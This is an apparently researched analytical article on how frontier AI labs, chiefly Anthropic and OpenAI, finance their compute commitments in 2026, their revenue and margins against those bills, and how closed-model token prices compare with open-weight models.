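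The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% despite Google's backstop, two percentage points more than A2. Epoch suggests lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of the backstop. The length of the lease may matter too. Anthropic leases its TPUs for only five years, so somebody will have to want the building for another set of chips during the second half of Fluidstack's lease.

### Which promises are firm?

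Lenders can rely much more on a lab's firm commitments, which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, than on its other commitments. Anthropic has at least $276.2 billion of firm commitments with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic pays only as the cloud providers deliver the capacity, so a provider that finishes a building a year late also waits a year for its money.

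A conditional commitment takes effect only if something else happens first, and a terminable one lets a party leave early. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, quote the filing that Anthropic made in early November. It put about $213.8 billion of the company's commitments in these two groups, out of a total of $895.4 billion. (A later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).)

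So just under a quarter of the total might never come due. But Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and only $4.3 billion of that is conditional or terminable.

Most of the conditions named in the filing also concern the supplier. Anthropic may owe nothing if the supplier can't get financing, a site or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Such conditions cancel some of Anthropic's bill if lenders pull back and the capacity isn't built, but they don't help if Anthropic's own customers leave for cheaper models.

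It can also leave the supplier in an awkward position. Nscale, another neocloud, has promised Anthropic its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Lenders will want a solid contract before they finance Nscale, but the contract is solid only if they provide the money. According to Parekh, the deal is worth $45 billion and Anthropic can withdraw if a large project in West Virginia is delayed. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running and planned to have nearly 500,000.

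Anthropic's deal to rent the Colossus data centres from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, shows how little of the money promised in a terminable contract may be certain. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) covers three years of payments. But either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's filing that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. Payments for 90 days at the full rate come to about $3.75 billion. By November the arrangement had grown to two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month, and the parties could give notice from January 2027 on one and March on the other.

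At that rate, SpaceX would receive about $37 billion in a year, far more than the $4.3 billion of conditional or terminable payments that Anthropic expects. Most of the SpaceX money therefore seems to be excluded from the $213.8 billion, perhaps because Anthropic counts only what it would owe before it could end the contract. If so, Anthropic's future spending is more flexible than the $213.8 billion suggests, though its reported commitments are firmer.

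### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Anthropic's suppliers also finance some of its payments to them. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, in effect IOUs, instead of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic adds the 9% annual interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so $1 billion of rent postponed for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

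Anthropic expects to pay more than $125.2 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Broadcom's notes could cover about a third of that. Critics call this circular financing because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales, and they use the same term when suppliers buy stakes in labs. A chipmaker that invests in a lab which then buys its chips has in effect exchanged chips for a stake.

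That may still be a good deal. Manufacturers often lend to their customers, and a stake in a fast-growing lab could be worth more than the chips. In the $34.5 billion chip loan, outside investors provided the cash and Broadcom promised only to cover losses, so "circular" is a fairer description of Broadcom's notes than of that loan.

The circular funding between labs and their suppliers matters most if demand weakens, because that is when the suppliers' money is least dependable. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, which the published contract leaves out. If customers moved to cheaper models and Anthropic missed the targets, it could lose funding as well as sales. DIGIT reports that Broadcom's expanded agreement with Anthropic also depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

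### If a lab cannot pay

A lab's late payment could do much more harm to an SPV than to a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler has other income and can wait, or add the shortfall to the next contract, as MZ says cloud companies usually do. An SPV has no other income and has to pay its lenders on schedule. If the lab wants lower rent, the SPV needs either money from a backstop or its lenders' agreement to take less. Even Broadcom, which can wait to be paid, charges for the risk, with 13% interest instead of 9% on notes issued during what its agreement calls a "Breach Period".

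If the lab defaults, the owner has to find another tenant, which is easier for the building than for the chips inside it. Powerloom's *The First Fissures* estimates that a well-located campus with a grid connection stays useful for 20 to 30 years, while the most advanced chips have only three to five years before much better ones arrive. Meta's Hyperion project avoids most of this problem because its $27.3 billion of senior debt doesn't pay for chips. Meta buys those itself and bears the loss in value as they age.

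The largest cloud companies are best able to absorb losses. Morgan Stanley puts the median credit rating of the stronger hyperscalers at AA-, and they can use spare chips for their own products or rent them to thousands of other customers. Their shareholders would take the first loss. But they also have large commitments. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Federal Reserve data showing more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. A hyperscaler that lost a lab as a customer would still owe rent on buildings it had leased for that lab.

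Oracle has large software and cloud businesses too, but it has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI. In July, S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade and six steps below AA-. PYMNTS's *The AI Boom's Second Act* (2025) pointed out that Oracle could in theory lease the capacity to someone else. But it would have large debts to repay while it looked for tenants, and other cloud companies might be looking for them too.

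Neoclouds have less to fall back on. Parekh reports that CoreWeave rents data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter periods. If a customer left after five years, CoreWeave could still owe ten years of rent on the building. It had $72 billion of liabilities in October, and bond investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance that it would miss payments. Its chief executive called the market's moves irrational.

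SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, is at a much earlier stage. It has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but needs $174 billion to fulfil them and hasn't finished any data centres. If OpenAI backed out now, SB Energy would lose much of that revenue before anyone had spent the money needed to earn it. Lenders would lose far more if OpenAI backed out in 2029.

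Private lenders' losses depend on the terms of their loans. In the Anthropic deal, B lenders are exposed to almost any fall in the value of the chips, while A2 lenders lose money only if both Anthropic and Broadcom fail. Much of the money behind such loans belongs to insurance customers and future pensioners, and the Federal Reserve lists insurers and pension funds among those who may bear losses. The Bank of England says SPVs and circular deals can make it hard to tell who bears the risk.

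Zitron (2026), in *Concentration Risk*, argues that almost every company in the AI industry depends too heavily on a few customers or investments, and that demand for AI doesn't justify what it costs. He thinks the danger is severe enough to cause a "Silicon Valley Financial Crisis". One of his examples is the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Crusoe is building for Oracle to lease to OpenAI. Each company in that chain depends on the next one to perform, and the money ultimately has to come from OpenAI. His sources told him in September that at most four of the campus's eight buildings were working, more than a year and a half after construction began.

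Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees limited near-term risk to the big cloud providers' contracts with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies that mainly sell compute would be more exposed if the compute shortage eased, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand for leased capacity.

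Moerdler and Zitron agree more than it seems, since Moerdler's worry about compute sellers is a milder version of Zitron's. Moerdler has the better case on the big clouds for 2027, because only part of the labs' spending comes due by then, and as long as compute is scarce a cloud provider can probably find another customer for capacity that a lab gives up. His argument is weaker for 2029 or 2030, when the annual payments will be much larger and the shortage may have ended. Investors had already begun to worry about a glut. In Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025), Howard Marks of Oaktree Capital Management warned that overbuilding could make some data centres uneconomic and bankrupt some of their owners.

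### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Lenders became much more demanding soon after Epoch published its case study. Morgan Stanley calculated that AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, as 高 reported in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. AI companies sold no investment-grade bonds in the American market in September.

The drop looks less dramatic in context. June was the busiest month of the year, and AI borrowing for the first nine months totalled $466 billion, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. Morgan Stanley called September a pause and attributed it to the rush to borrow earlier in the year, political and regulatory obstacles to new data centres, and a sharp rise in interest rates, which forced a rethink of some projects' terms. It did not list customers leaving the labs as a cause. Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging AI debt, so it has some reason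 to be optimistic, but its account fits the details of the deals that ran into trouble.

One of these was an $18 billion loan for an Oracle-linked data centre in New Mexico. Its quoted price in September was 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, Yam News reported. Banks that sold the whole loan at those prices would have lost nearly $2 billion. Buyers were worried about construction delays, the site's power supply and Oracle's growing debts. According to 董, Morgan Stanley was also struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre that Lambda operates, even after roughly doubling the yield.

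By late October, the Chinese financial site JRJ was reporting double-digit yields on some AI bonds and loans and a jump in the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle against default. The rise for Broadcom is a concern because its credit is supposed to make Anthropic's debt safe. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds he was describing, wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. His claim was too broad for the best-known borrowers, and technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars that same week.

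Anthropic's next chip loan was the best test of Epoch's conclusion. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) described the early plans, which also covered chips for other companies. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for Anthropic's chips and networking equipment, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The deal, known as Project North Star, was nearly twice the size of the one Epoch had studied.

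The deal almost fell through. 董 reports that some banks considered pulling out because they thought they would be paid too little for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the final weekend negotiating with them and won them over with higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will make up the difference between 72.5% of the unpaid rent and whatever the racks sell for. For example, if $60 billion of rent were unpaid and the racks sold for $25 billion, Broadcom would owe $18.5 billion. Lenders would then recover $43.5 billion, a little more than the banks' roughly $42 billion of senior loans.

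The riskier part of the debt has no such protection. Shortly before the deal closed, Anthropic was offering Blackstone a return of more than 10% on it, according to *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026). B lenders on the earlier loan had accepted 8.5%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a total return can include fees as well as interest, and interest rates had risen generally.

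Although the deal nearly collapsed, Anthropic can afford the higher rates fairly easily. Two extra percentage points of interest on $63 billion would cost about $1.3 billion a year, roughly 3% of what Anthropic now spends on compute. It would have suffered far more if the lenders had refused to lend.

Borrowing has recovered since September. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that corporate bond sales had passed the record set during the pandemic. EconoTimes put AI-related debt issuance for the year at $599 billion by late November, but didn't name the source of its estimate. If the estimate uses roughly the same definition as Morgan Stanley's, borrowers raised about $130 billion in two months. However, a Federal Reserve measure with different coverage had already passed $680 billion in October.

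Borrowing to build data centres has become more expensive. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the safest data-centre bonds rose from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% in November, and that analysts expect issuing these bonds to become much harder as yields approach 8%. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports a broader concern that there may not be enough capital to pay for everyone's plans.

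This is consistent with Epoch's August conclusion that financing was unlikely to be the *immediate* limit on the leading labs' compute, provided that established suppliers would share the risk. Anthropic got its $63 billion because Broadcom was willing to take on more of that risk. But Epoch also expected that later deals could become larger and cheaper if the first ones performed well, and so far they have become larger but not cheaper. Its conclusion also doesn't extend to neoclouds without backing from a company like Broadcom or Google, and by October financing had become the limit for some of them.

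Even for Anthropic, the conclusion may not hold for long. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for the labs by 2028. At North Star's price of about $42 billion per gigawatt, that would take more than $800 billion, nearly twice what all AI borrowers raised in the first nine months of 2026. The banks behind North Star plan to resell about half their loans as bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have agreed to a ceiling on the interest rate they will charge, so if market rates rise much further, they will have to sell the loans at a loss or keep them. Banks that keep them will be able to lend less for the next deal.

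## What the labs must earn to pay for their compute

All of these loans depend on the labs paying rent with money they have yet to earn. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. Over the following twelve months it expects to pay slightly more than that under contracts it has already signed, mostly for compute. OpenAI is further from covering its costs, since it spends about twice what it earns. Both labs have raised enough money to cover the difference for now, but their revenue must grow fast enough to close it before that money runs out.

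### From revenue to profit

A lab's income statement starts with revenue, mostly fees for tokens and subscriptions. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of revenue, which is mainly the compute used to answer paying customers' requests. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Gross profit has to cover the other operating costs, including salaries, sales, and the research and training behind the next model. What remains is the operating profit, or an operating loss if those costs exceed the gross profit.

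In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, according to Kahn. That gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But Anthropic's other costs came to about $14.6 billion, which left it with an operating loss of $693 million.

Compute for research was the largest of those other costs. Anthropic spent 55% of its first-half revenue on compute and infrastructure, as Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reported. That is about $9.0 billion. Even if the entire cost of revenue was compute, serving customers took only about 27% of the total. (Kahn puts research compute alone at $9.7 billion. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, so his figure probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.)

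The 27% is far below the two thirds that Deloitte forecast for inference across the industry, perhaps partly because labs also run their models a great deal while training them. Such a low share also makes gross margin a poor guide to whether a lab can pay its suppliers, who charge the same rent for a chip whether it is serving customers or training a new model.

Anthropic's net loss for the half-year, $80.7 billion, is an even worse guide. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) explains that most of the loss came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares, and that rise took no cash out of the company.

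### The same chips do both jobs

A lab can use many of the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. If more customers arrive than expected, a lab can temporarily move chips from research to serving them.

This flexibility is much less useful when customers leave. Suppose Anthropic loses $1 billion of revenue that cost $150 million to serve, in line with its 85% gross margin. If it still has to pay for the idle chips, giving them to its researchers only moves the $150 million from cost of revenue to research costs, and its operating result worsens by the full $1 billion.

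Training fewer models would save money only if Anthropic could hand back the chips or rent them to someone else. It would also be risky, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A lab that stopped developing models might be very profitable for a few months, but would then probably start losing customers to labs that hadn't stopped.

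Fixed compute costs have helped Anthropic so far. Lorica calculates that the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic, cited by Zinner, says its revenue grew faster than the cost of compute it had committed to in advance. If revenue fell while those costs stayed fixed, the ratio would fall just as quickly.

### A bigger quarter and a loss

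The ratio fell in the third quarter, although revenue kept rising. Anthropic published the unaudited quarterly figures on November 2 in the first amendment to its registration statement.

| Anthropic, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
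| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, so about 80% of the added revenue went to compute, up from about a third in the second quarter.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to two items, one of which was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

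The other was $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic rented under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. It didn't say how much more. If short-term compute cost 50% more, for example, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion, three times the operating loss. Much of the $5.0 billion probably went to SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX earned almost exactly that amount in the quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

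The adjusted margin leaves out the donation charge and the shares that Anthropic gives its employees. Paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, but it doesn't use cash needed to pay suppliers, so the adjusted figure is the better one here. Adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The short-term compute is still worrying because Anthropic needs to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, much of which doesn't exist yet.

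### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI is still private and hasn't published comparable accounts, so its third-quarter figures come from press reports about what it told investors on November 10. Revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, up from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09. The $10.9 billion leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. If its costs stayed the same, OpenAI would have to roughly double its revenue to break even.

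OpenAI's position isn't hopeless. Anthropic's ratio of losses to revenue was even worse in 2025, with an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, although the two companies' figures leave out different things. But OpenAI will depend on investors until its revenue catches up. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off selling shares to the public until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

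OpenAI's investors also have reason to doubt its forecasts. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October the company gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The $50 billion is more than four times the quarter's revenue because it is based on sales at the end of September, after months of growth.

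The two labs also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes what cloud companies charge customers for its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a cloud company sold $100 of model use and kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while OpenAI would record $80 of revenue. Both would have $80 left to pay for compute. The gap between Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion would probably be somewhat smaller if both labs counted revenue the same way.

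### Next year's bill

EconoTimes reported that Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments during the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than in its previous filing.

Some calculations use a lower compute bill of about $45.8 billion. Anthropic looks fairly safe on that figure, which is about 67% of its $68 billion annualised revenue. Its revenue could fall by about a third and still cover the bill.

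But Cape Fear Advisors' figure of $45.8 billion covers only longer-term commitments. It leaves out about $4 billion of conditional or terminable payments and, apparently, the rent for SpaceX's data centres. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, rent up to the earliest dates when Anthropic could leave would be roughly $19–25 billion, enough to explain the rest of the gap. If Anthropic stayed for the whole year, it would probably owe more than $70.7 billion in total.

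Anthropic also has to pay for things other than compute. A 15% adjusted margin on quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion implies adjusted costs of $14.4 billion. Compute was $9.9 billion of that, which leaves about $4.5 billion, or $18 billion a year, for salaries, sales and everything else. The table compares annualised revenue with the compute bill alone and with the compute bill plus these other costs.

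| Payments counted | Amount | To cover these payments, revenue | To cover other costs too, revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-term commitments | $45.8 billion | could fall by 33% | could fall by 6% |
| All expected payments | $70.7 billion | must rise by 4% | must rise by 31% |

The bottom row is the most realistic. It is slightly too pessimistic if some of the $70.7 billion is also counted in the other costs, or if Broadcom accepts notes instead of some rent. It is too optimistic if Anthropic keeps hiring or signs more contracts that start within the year, both of which seem likely.

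Revenue would only have to grow by about 11% a quarter for the year's total to reach the 31% rise. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that revenue over the next four quarters would be $193.6 billion if that pace continued, and $81.7 billion if growth slowed. The lower total matches a growth rate that keeps shrinking by about two thirds each quarter, as it did in the third, until revenue hardly grows. On that path, Anthropic could pay all of its compute bill but would be about $7 billion short on its other costs.

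Anthropic could easily find $7 billion. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It has since sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they opened on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day just above $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

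Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of it should go to the company, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows existing shareholders selling only about 3% of the shares offered.

Anthropic therefore has roughly $225 billion to draw on, before fees. If its revenue suddenly halved to $34 billion a year, it would be about $55 billion short over the next twelve months but could still pay its bills. Losing customers to cheaper models is very unlikely to cause a default in 2027, but later years are much harder to predict.

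### After 2027

The $900.9 billion total is spread over many years, with only about 8% due in the first twelve months. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. That later spending averages about $30 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic already earns.

The difficult period is October 2027 to December 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion from $451.6 billion leaves $381 billion for those 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. Other costs of $18 billion bring the total to $135 billion a year, twice Anthropic's present revenue.

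Revenue would have to grow by roughly 30% a year to reach that level by the middle of the period. This is far slower than Anthropic has ever grown, and the company could probably miss the target for a year or two without running out of cash. But the estimate assumes that other costs stay at today's level and that Anthropic signs no more contracts, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has bought. If other costs alone tripled to $54 billion, revenue would have to reach $171 billion, two and a half times the present level.

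Falling prices would make the target harder to hit. If the average price of its tokens halved, Anthropic would have to sell four times as many to double its revenue. Whether it could afford to serve them would depend on how many more tokens each chip could produce by then.

Anthropic may also need more cash up front than these averages suggest. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, because cloud companies bought the chips and rented them to it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company now plans to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres run by other companies. It would then pay for those chips years before earning back their cost.

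Anthropic told investors that it has to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Both can be true, since growth of 30% a year would be rapid for almost any other company of its size.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a lab has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so growth should fall short of the plan only about one time in ten.

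This policy is reassuring only if the forecasts are accurate. Amodei also described it before Anthropic signed its deals with SpaceX, so the company may have become less cautious since. According to Axios, he has told interviewers that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute.

### Customers who can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay only for what they use. Kahn reported that, as of June, customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future services. That is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Anthropic's own commitments are more than 80 times as large as those contracts.

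Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years. The discounts give up some revenue now to make later revenue more certain. This is probably a sensible trade given Anthropic's own commitments, though it makes the growth target a little harder to reach.

Two unnamed companies each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion together, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Reuters account of the draft prospectus. Some investors guessed that the two customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

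If the guess is right, the risk is greater than it looks from the 12%, because both tools let users choose among models from several labs. A programmer can switch models without changing tools, and either tool's maker could steer many programmers to another lab at once by changing which model it recommends. But 程 points out that companies often want several models, and that replacing one completely takes work.

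Anthropic's dependence on these two customers has probably fallen a lot since 2025. Even if both tripled their spending, they would provide only about 5% of its annualised revenue. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with 950 a year earlier. About 250 had spent more than $10 million.

Anthropic's wide customer base protects it if one company cuts its spending, but not if thousands do so at once, for example because a rival releases a better or much cheaper model. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers provide around half of its revenue. This makes it less exposed than Anthropic to corporate cost-cutting, though consumers can easily cancel their subscriptions too.

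### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%, or $6.8 billion, in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47%, or $5.4 billion, in the third. The dollar increase also shrank, so a larger base can't fully explain the lower growth rate.

Growth in the first half of 2026 was unusually fast, however. Anthropic's accounts imply that revenue grew by about 49% in the last quarter of 2025 and about 130% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth in the third quarter was therefore close to what it had been before the boom. People disagree about why the boom faded.

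Customers may have been cutting costs. Axios warned in June that a corporate backlash over AI bills would hurt Anthropic more than other labs because it depends heavily on businesses. Anthropic's accounts contain some evidence of this. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue compared with the second. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%. The cuts and discounts account for only about 5 points of a 97-point drop in the growth rate, but for around 40% of the shortfall in dollars added.

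Signs that customers used Anthropic's models less are harder to find. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were paying roughly nine times what they had paid a year earlier. But the measure covers a whole year, so a weak summer might not show up in it. Anthropic also paid extra for short-term compute, which a company with falling demand would be unlikely to do.

Rivals' models are a better explanation. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality. He reports that people disliked three successive versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, a few disappointing releases could slow its growth within a quarter.

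OpenAI's results support him. Its business revenue doubled in the third quarter and made up about half of the total, so it must have risen by about $2.5 billion. That is larger than the slowdown at Anthropic, which added $1.4 billion less revenue than it had the quarter before. If companies had simply been spending less on AI, OpenAI's sales to them wouldn't have doubled.

The figures don't show that OpenAI's new revenue came from Anthropic's customers. OpenAI had also cut its prices, so some companies may have switched to it to save money, in which case the switch reflected both cost-cutting and competition. A switch from one frontier lab to another matters much less to the claim about a demand bottleneck than a switch to open-weight models, because the money still goes to a company with large compute commitments.

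Mowshowitz also mentions Anthropic's data-retention rules for Fable. Some businesses that handle confidential information may have avoided Anthropic's best model because they didn't want a supplier to keep copies of what they send. Anthropic would then have lost revenue even if customers were happy with the price and quality. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell how much business Anthropic lost this way.

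The weakest explanation is that companies use AI less in the third quarter, perhaps because of summer holidays. OpenAI grew by nearly 50% despite the holidays, and in 2025 Anthropic earned more in the third quarter, $1.38 billion, than in the whole first half.

Customers who broke Anthropic's rules may also have distorted the figures. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy. It hasn't broken the estimate down by quarter, but if it earned most of that revenue in the first half and then cut those customers off, part of the slowdown came from enforcing the policy.

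Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. A popular new model could make that happen quickly. But if competition is the main reason for the slowdown, Anthropic may have to keep cutting prices to win customers back, and usage would then have to grow even more to pay for its compute.

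## How much more closed models cost, and why

How far the labs may have to cut prices depends on what the alternatives cost. In late 2026, the best closed models cost roughly six to twenty times as much per token as strong open-weight models from Zhipu and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers. The gap in cost per task is often smaller, and OpenAI's smallest model is now about as cheap as the cheapest open-weight models.

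### Prices in late 2026

The newest prices for closed models come mainly from the companies' own lists: OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. In *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, Franzen (2026) compared most of the open-weight models in September. Prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Price as of |
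|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading closed models** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 | December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4 | $20 | December |
| **The labs' cheaper models** | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | November |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $2 | $10 | September |
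| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | $0.75 | $3.75 | December |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | November |
| **Open-weight models** | | | |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $3 | $15 | July |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | $1.40 | $4.40 | September |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.66–1.32 | $1.98–3.96 | September |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.30 | $1.20 | September |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.15–0.30 | $0.60–1.20 | September |

DeepSeek charges the higher of its two prices at peak hours.

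The company in the first section's example, whose software reads 400 million tokens a month and writes 50 million, would now pay $5,200 a month for Fable 5.2. It would pay $1,300 for GPT-6.2 Sol, $780 for GLM-5.3, $90 to $180 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and $65 for GPT-6 Luna.

Some closed models cost less than open-weight ones. Moonshot, for example, charges more for its open-weight Kimi K3 than OpenAI does for Sol. At the bottom of the market, the prices of closed and open-weight models have also moved closer together. DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million output tokens for V4 Flash in April and at least twice that for its successor in September, while OpenAI cut Luna's output price from $6 to 50 cents.

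### From price per token to cost per task

Models need very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. The economist Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, shows this with figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its Intelligence Index is a suite of tests covering reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. In July 2026, running the whole suite once cost:

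| Model | Output price per million tokens | Whole suite | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI, closed) | $6 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the suite on it cost only 29% less. This is mainly because Kimi generated about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for the models that Artificial Analysis tests. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of the $2,437 total. With the median number of tokens, the run would have cost about $1,430, or 58% less than Sol's.

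GLM-5.2's price advantage over Fable 5 held up much better. Running the suite on GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much, in line with the difference in token prices. Grok 4.5, a closed model, cost even less to run on the suite, although its output tokens are priced higher than GLM-5.2's.

These totals include the cost of wrong answers, so they aren't quite the cost of finished work. Most of the models also ran at maximum effort, which makes them reason for longer. OpenAI notes that higher effort doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens, and therefore the bill. A customer who chose a lower setting might pay much less for the same model.

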